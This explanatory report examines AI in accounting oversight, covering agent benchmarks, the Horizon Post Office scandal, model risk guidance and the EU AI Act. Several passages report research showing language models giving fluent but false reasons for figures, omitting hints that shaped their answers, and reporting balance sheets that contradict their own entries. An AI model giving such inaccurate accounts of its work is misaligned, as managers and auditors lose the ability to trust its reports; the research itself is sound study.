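AccountingBench, by the New York company Penrose Labs, tested models on closing the books of a real software company, using a year of its data, and compared their results with a human accountant's. After one month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, but the models did worse as the year went on.

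One reason to expect an agent's errors to accumulate is that each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. An agent that leaves out the same £5,000 cost every month will have understated the year's costs by £5,000 at the end of January and by £60,000 at the end of December. A manager who checks the first close carefully and later ones less carefully is looking hardest when the accumulated error is likely to be smallest.

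Benchek and colleagues built a larger test. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks around ten invented companies, each shown as it stood at the end of a month. An agent had to find and read an average of 7.5 files per task, and the experts had planted contradictions in those files. They also wrote about 14 yes-or-no criteria for grading each answer. Nine models each tried every task eight times.

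| Measure | Best result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Criteria met on a typical attempt | 56.4% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Tasks fully right at least once in eight attempts | 21.5% (Muse Spark 1.1) |
| Tasks fully right in all eight attempts | 2.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The figures for complete tasks are low partly because an agent must meet every criterion to complete a task. An agent that met each of 14 criteria 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a task only about half the time. It would succeed eight times in a row on fewer than one task in 200. A set of accounts with one wrong balance still needs correcting, so the stricter measures are closer to what a controller cares about, although some of those criteria matter far more than others.

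In *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, Mercor, the company that built the test, attributes 59% to 79% of the three best models' failures to reasoning rather than missing information. For example, an agent might identify a discrepancy early on and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. A manager who spot-checks the log could miss this error, because the log would show the agent correctly identifying the discrepancy.

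Scores have since risen. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Gemini 4 Argon first at 71.5%, plus or minus 4.8 points. The test now has 100 tasks instead of 160, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 56.4% is real improvement, though some of it probably is. Even so, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* concludes that the best agents cannot yet close the books reliably. Mercor sells data for training AI models and its partner Ramp sells finance software, so both have an interest in the subject, but neither has an obvious reason to want low scores.

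Another software supplier, DualEntry, runs a test that mixes accounting questions with practical work. The top score was 77.3% in an earlier round with 19 models, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, and 84.2% among 42 models by August 2026, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). In a round covered by ERP News, models got over 90% of transaction classifications and journal entries right but did significantly worse on more complex work such as the month-end close. DualEntry has a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells the controls that it argues companies need around AI models, but the other two tests show the same pattern.

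Some companies already leave most of their bookkeeping to software. *Month-End Is Now Just Another Day*, from the newsletter of the venture capital firm a16z, reports that 99.86% of the entries in one supplier's system needed no manual work at the month-end close. A company with 100,000 entries would have 140 left to handle manually. But these may be the estimates and corrections on which the month's profit depends, and the percentage counts a £4 bank charge the same as a £400,000 provision for bad debts.

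### Why a fluent reason may be false

The finance manager can ask the agent why it put October's freight at £18,000. Suppose it answers that it averaged the last three bills. The model produces this answer, like all its text, as a likely continuation of what came before. It can draw on the log of its earlier steps, but the log does not contain the calculations inside the model that led to those steps. Accountants often estimate a bill by averaging recent ones, so "I averaged the last three bills" is a likely answer even if the agent copied £18,000 from the annual budget.

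LIME and SHAP at least measure how a model's output responds to its inputs. A written answer need not involve any measurement at all.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how far a model's explanations of its answers can be trusted. They had two models write out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions, and added cues that favoured a wrong answer. In some prompts the user mentioned which answer he suspected was right, and in others the correct option in every worked example was A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the answer favoured by the cue, only one mentioned the cue, while the rest gave reasons related to the question.

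In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) followed this up with newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They put hints in the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, then tried hints that were hard to apply, and reported in August 2025 that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed they had used the hints.

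The difficulty of the step therefore seems to matter. If an agent has to add up thirty bills in writing, its text will probably show what it did, because it needs the text to do the sum. If it only has to pick a plausible number, it needs no written steps, and any reason it gives may be made up afterwards. All of these models are now out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The reason for doubt still applies, since training a model to give convincing answers does not by itself make them accurate about what it did.

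A language model can write a persuasive-looking justification for almost any figure. This leaves an auditor worse off than with an expert system, whose trace at least listed the rules it had applied.

### Links to documents and sums that can be rerun

The finance manager would do better to ask what supports the £18,000. Suppose the last three freight bills were £15,500, £16,200 and £16,900. Their average is £16,200, so the agent's reason is wrong. She can find this out in a minute without learning anything about the model, then replace the figure or ask where the other £1,800 came from.

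If the three bills had averaged £18,000, the agent's statement might still have been false about what it did. But the bills would have supported the figure well, which is usually enough for the October accounts. The false statement would matter more for November, because an agent that copied a budget figure that happened to be right may copy a wrong one next time.

Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of support in *FinBalance*. They gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses. Each model had to write journal entries that cited these documents, then produce a balance sheet, which states what a business owns and owes. The researchers compared each balance sheet with the correct one. They also entered each model's journal entries into ordinary ledger software to calculate the balance sheet those entries implied.

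The balance sheet a model reported often differed from the one its entries produced. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the model reported a correct one in only 6.7%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. The best of the six models reported a correct balance sheet 46% of the time. In one example, a model reports current assets of $48,500 when its entries add up to $51,300. A manager who read only the finished statement would see no sign of the error, but a program that reruns the entries finds the missing $2,800 at once.

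The links were also unreliable. In a smaller set of cases, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger instructions about citation reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points. A link therefore doesn't prove that the document supports the entry, but it is easier to check than a stated reason because a manager can open the document. If the £18,000 links to a bill from a different haulier, she can see that the bill doesn't support it. She can't tell whether a sentence about an average is true until she does the calculation.

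Tumpati and colleagues also used software to show the models where their balance sheets disagreed with their entries. Given one chance to revise, models from three families produced correct balance sheets 30 to 33 percentage points more often. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at recognising documents that contradicted each other. A likely reason is that a model pushed to make its figures agree will do so even when it should report that the bank statement and the ledger cannot both be correct. A company that adds such a check should therefore keep a separate one for contradictions in the documents.

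The study tested mostly small or cheap models, with GPT-5 set to low effort, so stronger ones would probably score higher. But the artificial records should have made the work easier, because they were clean and complete, and the accounting policies were fixed in advance.

A similar comparison works for actions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) puts agents in charge of simulated businesses for a quarter. In 136 cases, an agent wrote down a numerical forecast of demand for a product, and the paper compares that forecast with the quantity the agent stocked. If an agent forecasts sales of 40 units and stocks 90, the forecast was not the whole reason for the order. A manager could make the same comparison for an agent that buys stock, provided that she requires it to write down a forecast first. The 136 cases came from 485 simulated quarters,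 which suggests that agents seldom write down a numerical forecast unless told to.

Some entries cannot be checked by repeating a calculation. Whether a £6,000 roof repair is an expense for the month or adds to the value of the building depends on what the builder did and on the company's accounting policy. The invoice helps, but someone still has to make the judgement. A link to a source document also cannot show a fact that nobody recorded, such as the 60-day terms that the wholesaler's sales director agreed in a conversation.

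### The time spent checking

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that checking AI output takes up much of the time that AI saves. In both cases, a supplier of finance software stood to gain from that result.

Sage, which sells accounting software, paid the research firm IDC to survey 2,275 finance leaders and others who influence their decisions. In their brief on the survey, *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, Permenter and Bindels (2026) report that people spent about 26% of the time AI saved reconstructing how it had produced its outputs, by tracing data and assumptions. Respondents also said that senior finance leaders spent about 12.9 hours a week on checking.

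That second figure is hard to use because, as Permenter and Bindels say, respondents may have given either their own hours or those of a whole group of leaders. In its press release, *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), Sage left out this caution and wrote that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week checking AI outputs. It also reported that 19% of American respondents spend 30 hours or more. It seems unlikely that almost one in five spends most of the working week on this, so many of them were probably counting their colleagues' hours too. The two documents also give different figures for the share of respondents in North America, 46% in the brief and 63% in the press release.

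Datarails, another supplier, surveyed 270 chief financial officers and found that finance teams spent 26% of their working week checking AI output, according to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*. The IDC percentage is the same only by coincidence, because it is a share of the time saved. Two-thirds said their most common frustration was confident answers based on incorrect data, and 56% had seen colleagues get different answers from the same prompt and data. The wholesaler's early payment formula would always have given two people the same result for the same invoice.

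In the IDC survey, 71% of respondents said they would veto an AI system that was 99% accurate if it could not show its reasoning. Such a veto can be sensible. If 100 of a company's 10,000 entries are wrong and nothing indicates which, a reviewer has to check all 10,000 to find them. But written reasoning would help her only if it accurately reflected how the system reached its answer, or if it pointed to something she could check. In interviews with IDC, finance leaders asked for things they could check, namely data sources, assumptions and lists of exceptions. The Cologne experiments also showed that an explanation does not necessarily help the people who want it.

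Neither survey compared firms that checked more with firms that checked less. Some of the time spent checking is worthwhile, and a finance team that did no checking would be a greater worry.

### How fast the models improve and change

The opening claim about pace was that systems change faster than managers learn them, whereas Wiener worried about how fast machines act.

General capability has grown quickly. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a modelling choice that had raised recent values by up to 20%. Other groups estimate a doubling time nearer four months, which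 still means an eightfold increase in a year. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The leading model also changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A company that always used the leading model would complete only one or two month-end closes with each model before switching.

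Frequent model changes make it hard to learn how a system behaves. Two monthly closes in a row without a serious error are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that failed in three months out of four would still produce two clean closes in a row one time in 16. After 24 clean closes, a monthly failure rate above about 12% is unlikely, but the model will have changed many times by then.

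The controller can learn how reliable a new model is more quickly by testing it. If she checks 300 randomly chosen entries and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. At two minutes per entry, this takes ten hours for each new model. She can also have every new model close a few past months whose correct results she knows. It should close each month several times, because Benchek and colleagues found that success on one attempt does not reliably predict success on the next. Random checks can miss a rare but enormous error, so she should check the largest entries separately.

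A company does not have to use the leading model. Its supplier may keep one model for a year, or change it without telling anyone. An unannounced change is worse for the manager than even frequent announced ones, because she will keep relying on the old model's record, which no longer applies.

### How fast firms adopt AI

Adoption has grown more slowly than capability, and estimates of it depend on who is surveyed. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that the share of businesses with at least ten employees using some form of AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Only 18% used language models. Among the businesses that used AI, the average number of AI technologies rose from 1.4 to 1.6, and only 10% reported extensive use, or under 4% of all businesses of this size. The ONS also cites a UK estimate of 71%, about twice its own 35%, based on surveys of senior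 executives.

Surveys of finance leaders give higher figures still. In Deloitte's *Q2 2026 CFO Signals Survey* (2026), 93% of chief financial officers said their organisations used AI for key operations. Gartner's figures for finance departments were much lower and barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Consero's *AI Deployment in Finance Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that the share of finance leaders who called AI broadly or fully embedded in their work rose from 22% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. Consero's survey covered 102 people at companies backed by venture capital or private equity, according to WICPA's *Only 3% of finance leaders are skeptical of future AI payoffs* (2026). A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and such investors tend to push for new technology.

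The official figures, which are the best guide to ordinary firms, show that most British businesses did not report using a language model in mid-2026. Most managers therefore cannot yet be struggling to understand one at work, although staff may use such tools without the firm's knowledge. The concern about pace applies mainly to the minority of firms that adopt quickly, some of which seem to be moving faster than they would like. In the Datarails survey, three-quarters of finance chiefs felt high or very high pressure to bring in more AI, but only 7% thought their department's procedures were ready for it.

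### What managers know

A gap can grow only if what managers need to know increases faster than what they do know. This part of the claim has the least evidence.

TechRadar's *Is AI really helping your SMB?* reports on a survey by the business website Startups.co.uk in which a quarter of business leaders struggled to explain AI outputs to people with an interest in the business, and only 22% could do so easily. In the same survey, 37% used AI to automate payments to suppliers and 32% used it for audit and compliance. This appears to be the survey of more than 400 founders, owners and executives that O'Sullivan (2026) describes in *Business founders don't trust AI, yet half are leaking sensitive data anyway*. Startups.co.uk produced it in partnership with the software company Sage, which was also behind another of the year's most quoted findings on the subject.

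The question asks people to rate their own ability. Some who said they could easily explain the outputs may have been repeating what the AI had told them, and some who struggled may have understood the system's limits better than those who found it easy. A founder who can explain why a payment went out may still not know how often such payments are wrong.

Other surveys have the same weakness. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports that 32% of UK employees in one survey could not understand or explain how AI produced its outputs. The recruitment firm La Fosse surveyed more than 2,000 people who work in technology. Its article *New survey shows business leaders are the biggest AI risk to organisations* reports that 65% of top executives acknowledged that people at their level had made decisions about AI without the right expertise. The article then offers ways to close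 the skills gap.

Governments have no interest in selling software, but they have not measured managers' knowledge directly either. The Australian government's *AI adoption insights* (2026) attributes the low use of agents and other complex applications partly to firms' lack of confidence in understanding how the tools work. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 84% of businesses that used AI reported at least some human input or checking. This shows that someone looks at the output, but not that they could recognise a mistake. The ONS periodically asks businesses whether a lack of expertise has held up their use of AI, and about 18% of those with 100 to 249 employees said it had in June 2026. This is the closest thing to an independent measure over time, but the answers depend on what a firm is trying to do. A firm with no plans for AI has no lack of expertise to report, while a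 firm that learns more about AI may become more aware of what it doesn't know.

None of these surveys tests what managers know or tracks it over time. Each year, researchers could plant ten errors in a month's accounts from the system each controller currently uses and count how many the controllers find. If the average fell from six to four over three years while the accounts stayed equally hard to check, the claim would have solid support. The evidence so far shows that capability has grown fast, adoption has been uneven and many managers feel they do not fully understand these systems, but it does not show whether the gap is growing.

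### Whether better models are harder to understand

METR's and Epoch AI's figures measure what the best general models can do, mostly in fields such as programming and mathematics. They do not measure how complicated a company's accounting software is, or how quickly managers are losing their understanding of it. The wholesaler may still forecast its cash with the same 500 trees in 2026. A more capable model can also make a system easier to manage, if it makes fewer mistakes or follows the company's instructions more reliably. If a model is already too large for a person to trace, making it ten times larger does not reduce a manager's understanding any further.

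Managers had to work with systems they did not understand long before language models, and they did not always cope. Ackoff's stock-control case is an early example. Ackoff could find the fault in old reports because the program had made the same mistake every time. But an agent that gets a task right one day and wrong the next leaves no such regular pattern, and a change of model may remove a pattern that someone has just found.

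One objection is that plain language makes systems easier to examine. Gregor and Benbasat found that users of expert systems ignored explanations that took effort to get, but a manager can now type "Which October bills did you leave out?" without learning any software. She can also ask follow-up questions, which a SHAP chart doesn't allow. And she can ask the agent to turn its method into something permanent, such as a spreadsheet formula that averages the last three freight bills. The opaque system has then produced an interpretable model, which calculates the estimate without the agent.

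That benefit depends on what she asks for. She can easily compare a list of omitted bills with the folder, and anyone can test a formula. It is just as easy to ask the agent why it chose a figure, but she cannot check the answer. An experienced controller will probably notice the difference. A trainee who has never closed a month without an agent may not, especially if years of reliance keep her from developing the skill. Being able to ask questions easily can therefore help careful managers learn more, but it can also make careless managers more confident. No one has yet tested which effect is larger among people who manage accounts.

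## 1999 to 2026: duties to understand and to keep records

A finance manager who doubts an agent's freight estimate can at least check the haulier's bills, but many people who ran British post office branches in the 2000s could not see the records behind a figure that might ruin them. Their accounting system, Horizon, was conventional software that followed rules written by programmers and did not learn from data. It was opaque to the branches because other people held the records.

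### The missing money in post office branches

Subpostmasters ran branches under contract to the Post Office. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and operated Horizon, the computer system they used. Horizon recorded every counter transaction, from stamps to pensions and electricity bills, and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) considered it extraordinarily complicated even for a computer system. Horizon had begun as a joint project with the government's benefits department, which withdrew, and the Post Office had kept adding services for hundreds of client organisations.

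Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster compared the branch's cash and stock with Horizon's figures. Suppose a branch starts with £8,000 in cash, takes in £60,000 and pays out £55,000. Horizon shows £13,000, but the subpostmaster counts £11,000. A clerk may have stolen £2,000 or handed a customer too much, or Horizon may have recorded a £2,000 deposit twice. The shortfall looks the same in each case. To find the cause, she needs a list of the transactions and a way to check it against what the clerk typed.

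She could see a log of transactions for only 42 days at first, and later for 60. Under the 42-day limit, she had one week left at the end of a five-week period before the log of its first day disappeared. She could print the log on a till roll, but a Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll for one busy day would be. Only the audit data showed which keys someone had pressed. Fujitsu held that data, and the Post Office had to request it under a contract that set charges for requests.

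Fraser found that even the Post Office's own managers relied on Fujitsu to tell them whether a fault in Horizon had caused a shortfall. They still maintained that the system was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause, and they blamed subpostmasters for carelessness or crime.

About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, some lost everything, and some took their own lives. By 30 September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation, an average of about £120,000 each, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. In 2024, the advisory firm Kroll found that Capture, software that some branches had used before Horizon, was probably faulty too.

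### What the court found in 2019

Alan Bates and other subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Fraser's judgment of December 2019 covers three versions of the system.

| Version | Main years of use | Fraser's view of its robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | 2000 to 2010 | "not remotely robust" |
| First online version | 2010 to 2017 | Slightly better, but "questionable" |
| Later online version | From 2017 | Far better than either earlier version |

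For the first two, Fraser found a material risk that Horizon had caused a given shortfall. Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. Fraser found more, and his *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists them with the years branches experienced them. Some went undiscovered for years, and Horizon had not alerted subpostmasters to them. In one case Horizon doubled a foreign currency discrepancy and Fujitsu blamed the user, which Fraser called inexplicable.

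Fujitsu's staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Until about 2017, Fujitsu did not keep adequate logs of how its staff used these powers. So even a subpostmaster who checked every transaction in her log could not be sure that her branch had made them all.

In many years the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts, but nobody could say how often Horizon had been wrong, because neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu had kept usable figures on how many corrections resulted from software faults. Those figures would have given managers the record of the system's behaviour that they lacked. The experts agreed that the latest version was robust partly because people had found and repaired faults in live use. Fraser therefore refused to treat its good record as evidence about earlier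 versions. Likewise, if a company's new language model produces clean accounts, that is little evidence about whether the old model's entries were correct.

Subpostmasters could operate Horizon and understood its basic calculation, which was to add what came in to the opening cash and subtract what went out. A training course would have repeated this without telling them how often the system made mistakes or what had caused a particular shortfall. They needed that information and had to get it from the organisation that was accusing them.

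### The presumption that a computer works

Before 2000, courts in England and Wales could admit computer evidence only if someone could establish that the computer had been working properly, according to Harris (2025). Courts now presume that the computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended such a presumption in 1997, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020).

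The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the machine. But it requires the person who disputes the figure to produce evidence, and in the Horizon cases the other side or its supplier held that evidence. A defendant with 42 days of till roll could hardly prove that a bug existed.

Reform has been slow. Nine lawyers and technical experts sent the Ministry of Justice their proposals in November 2020. The ministry's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), opened more than four years later and accepted responses until April 2025. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, the ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, published after the first volume of the Horizon inquiry's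 report came out in July 2025, said the presumption was still in force and called for urgent reform. In July 2026 the government accepted proposals to let police use AI to sort and summarise evidence, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Those proposals do not change the presumption.

AI makes the presumption harder to apply. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the ministry, argues that both the old rule and the new one are out of date for systems whose outputs are probabilities. In the wholesaler's cash forecast, for example, the model was operating as its developer intended when it gave the £300,000 invoice a 0.95 chance of payment. A court could safely presume that the model was working properly and still know nothing about whether the customer would pay.

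Companies can create a similar presumption through their own rules. SAP requires a department to justify any large departure from the machine's forecast, which is fair only if the department has access to the records.

### Controllers as translators

Ackoff wanted companies to train managers to evaluate a system before installing it. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) asks for much the same thing. Its example is Diana, a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur who answers to regulators for a lending model's decisions. She questions the model, flags suspect outputs and takes responsibility for correcting them. A bank can perhaps find enough people like Diana, but a wholesaler's finance manager, who also handles wages and deals with the company's bank, may need to share this work with others.

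Controllers already help managers understand the data their systems produce. Järvenpää, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Controllers’ role in managerial sensemaking and information trust building*, studied a Finnish food company with more than 2,000 employees and sales of about €945 million. It had installed a business intelligence system, which gathers data from across a company into standard reports and charts. The researchers interviewed 12 managers and controllers in late 2015. Managers liked having a single set of figures but worried about missing something important in so much data. They relied on controllers to choose what mattered and explain what it meant. The sales director began his day in the controller's office, where he learned in a five-minute conversation what he had to do next.

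This saves managers time, but a manager who gets her information from a controller has to trust his selection as well as the system. One finance chief said of his chief executive, "I decide what he should know." In another remark, a finance chief said that now the company had standard reports, "you cannot challenge them anymore". He meant it as praise, because people had stopped arguing over whose figures were right. But standard figures end such arguments whether or not they are right, which makes the remark uncomfortable to read after the Horizon judgment.

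Järvenpää and colleagues studied how controllers build trust but did not test whether the trusted figures were correct. They found that people trusted data more when they had entered it themselves, whatever its quality. The system they studied was not AI, and a controller who can trace a sales report back to its invoices may be unable to trace a prediction through 500 decision trees. The study supports the claim that managers will accept a controller as interpreter, but it gives no evidence that the controller will interpret a learned model correctly.

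Jalonen's (2019) master's thesis at Tampere University, *Management Accounting Information in Decision-Making*, proposes a new role, the "data accountant", who would translate managers' needs for the AI and then explain its results and logic to the managers. The thesis draws on 11 interviews at four companies about decisions such as production forecasts and sales targets. None of the companies used AI for these decisions, so the role was untested.

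The first half of the job may be more valuable than the second. Most explanation methods carry information from the model to the manager, but the wholesaler's forecast failed because information did not get from the manager to the model. A data accountant who asked the sales director each month what had changed could have learned about the new 60-day terms, adjusted the forecast by hand and told the developer what the model was missing. The accountant would need to know which inputs the model uses, but not how to follow its trees.

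### Specialists who test the model

A translator depends on somebody having checked that the model's output is worth considering. Banks have the most experience of such checks. In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It told banks to have each model challenged by people other than its developers and users, with the skill to find its weaknesses and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The guidance divided their work into three parts, each of which would have revealed something different at the wholesaler.

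They first examine whether the design makes sense. A specialist who read the list of inputs would ask why a model of payment dates does not use the contract's due date. They also monitor the model in use, which would reveal that the feed of credit ratings had stopped in March. Finally, they compare its outputs with what happened.

The specialist can make that comparison with very little mathematics and without examining how the model works. Suppose the supplier says that receipts will fall within £150,000 of the forecast in nine months out of ten. Over two years, they should fall outside that range in two or three months. If they do so in seven, either the supplier's claim is wrong or the company has been very unlucky, because a forecast as accurate as the supplier says would miss seven or more times in two years less than 1% of the time.

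The guidance also covered models that banks bought from suppliers. If a supplier would not reveal its code, the bank was to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output changed, and on comparing the output with other models and with actual results. The Post Office could have done some of this with Horizon, for example by running a known set of transactions through a test branch every week and checking the balance. This would not have caught every bug, but it would have given managers their own evidence of whether Horizon was accurate.

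A small company can seldom afford independent specialists. In the wholesaler's finance office, the same two people may choose the software, use it and judge it. They can still keep a monthly list of forecasts and receipts, and pay an outsider to review the design once.

### Tracing one wrong forecast

Cobbe and colleagues base reviewability on English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. A judge usually asks whether the official made the decision properly, not whether the result was right. The judge may check, for example, that the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and did not hand to somebody else a decision that was hers to make. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues argue that people can review automated decisions in much the same way, mostly without an explanation of the model's workings,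 if the organisation keeps suitable records from the first discussion of the system to the effects of its decisions.

At the end of October, the wholesaler has received £2.1 million instead of the forecast £2.4 million, and the finance manager has had to borrow £200,000 to pay the bills. She asks her controller to find out why, and he works backwards from the result.

| Stage | Record he opens | What he learns |
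|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Forecast and receipts for each invoice | One unpaid invoice accounts for £285,000 of the £300,000 gap |
| Use | The inputs and output for that invoice on 1 October | The model had an unbroken history of prompt payment and gave 0.95 |
| Model building | The developer's notes on which inputs to include | The developer left out contract terms because every customer then had 30 days |
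| Commissioning | The agreed purpose and assumptions | Nobody had the job of telling finance when terms changed |

The developer's choice was sensible at the time. If all the old invoices have the same terms, a question about terms cannot separate prompt payers from late ones. The choice became a mistake in September, when the sales director agreed to 60 days. Retraining the model on the latest invoices would not fix this, because it would have only one customer with longer terms to learn from. The company needs someone to report each change of terms and a rule for adjusting those invoices by hand.

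With only the first two records, the controller would probably have wrongly blamed the customer. He would have seen an excellent customer suddenly fail to pay £300,000, and might have advised the manager to stop deliveries to the company's largest account. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about the source of a problem. The next version of the model could make the same mistake by learning from October's data that this customer pays late.

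These records need not be large. With 400 invoices a month, the first two come to 4,800 lines a year, which fits in a spreadsheet, and the other two are a few pages long. Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything, partly because the company would hold more personal data than it should. They say the information should be relevant, accurate, in proportion to the need, and clear to whoever will read it. They also insist that an organisation record what people actually do, which often differs from the written procedure. For example, the wholesaler's manual may well say that sales tells finance about new terms, even if this doesn't always happen.

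How long to keep the records depends on how old the causes of an error can be. The developer's note might be three years old when the controller needs it, far longer than Horizon's 42 days. The organisation also has to log who can change the records and who has done so. Because this kind of review comes after the loss, it could not have helped in October, but it can stop the wholesaler from borrowing another £200,000 in November for the same reason.

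### What European law requires

European Union law gives some people the right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. She asked how the agency had reached that result. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled (case C-203/22) that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

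The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, which separates transparency from explainability. It suggested that the agency might meet the duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual statements that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the agency believed that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court in charge, which would weigh the two interests, so a supplier can no longer settle the matter by saying that its model is confidential.

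The ruling protects people about whom a computer makes significant decisions. It gives a finance manager no right to an explanation of her cash forecast. It may help her indirectly, because a company that has to explain a score to a customer must first get the explanation from its supplier.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts duties on providers, which develop or sell a system, and on deployers, which use it. The articles that set out these duties are the most directly relevant to what people should understand.

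| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI generally | Take measures so that staff know enough about AI for their work |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can interpret, override and stop it |
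| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and keep logs for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployers of most listed high-risk systems | On request, explain the system's part in a decision to a person it significantly affects |

Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Experiments on explanations provide little evidence that awareness alone is enough to prevent this.

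Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 4, on AI literacy, took effect in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it into a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy, so a company that plans its training around Article 4 should work from the amended text.

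As adopted, Article 4 set no syllabus and no test, so a company could decide that an hour of slides on what a language model is was enough. Staff would learn more from reviewing their own system's past mistakes. Each person would say whether she would have accepted, for example, the October forecast, and then learn what happened.

### The accounting uses outside the high-risk class

The Act's stricter duties would not apply to most of the systems in this history. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, choosing job applicants, and monitoring or evaluating workers. It does not include forecasting cash or sales, estimating the cost of a new car, controlling stock, or closing the books. The entry on credit explicitly excludes software that detects financial fraud.

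Whether a system falls in the class depends more on its use than on its method, so a manager may change its legal position without changing its code. The wholesaler's 500 trees are outside the class as long as the company uses them to forecast receipts. If it used the same probabilities to decide whether to give credit to a café owner who trades under her own name, it could be assessing an individual's creditworthiness. A program that flags unusual journal entries is also outside the class, but a finance director who used its alerts to rate the clerks who posted them would bring it closer to the entry on monitoring workers.

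The Act also grades systems by the harm they may do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bad cost estimate can lose a company far more money than a bad hiring decision, but the loss usually falls on the company's owners, and the law leaves them to protect their own interests.

Older duties partly fill the gap. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and management must assess each year whether its controls over those reports work. Neither duty has an exception for figures that come from AI. If an AI agent posts £18,000 of freight costs, management should be able to show who or what checked the entry, against which documents, and what happens when the check fails. That is much harder if the only evidence is the agent's own account of what it did.

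Auditors need comparable evidence about their own tools. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audit that covers what firms should document. A review published alongside it found that the largest firms approved automated tools before use but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. ACCA had argued in 2020 that accountants need explainable systems to remain sceptical of them, and without such monitoring a firm cannot tell whether its accountants remain sceptical.

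### Whether human oversight can replace explanations

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 experts whether they agreed with the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability*, which reprints the resulting article, reports that 23 of them (77%) disagreed or strongly disagreed.

Their main argument was that people cannot oversee what they do not understand. Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M said that effective oversight depends on explainability. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that without explainability, the human becomes a rubber stamp. Another panellist, Chow, thought human oversight could even increase the need for explanations, because people would otherwise have a dangerous illusion of control. Others pointed out that explanations also let the person affected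 by a decision, like the customer in the Austrian case, contest it.

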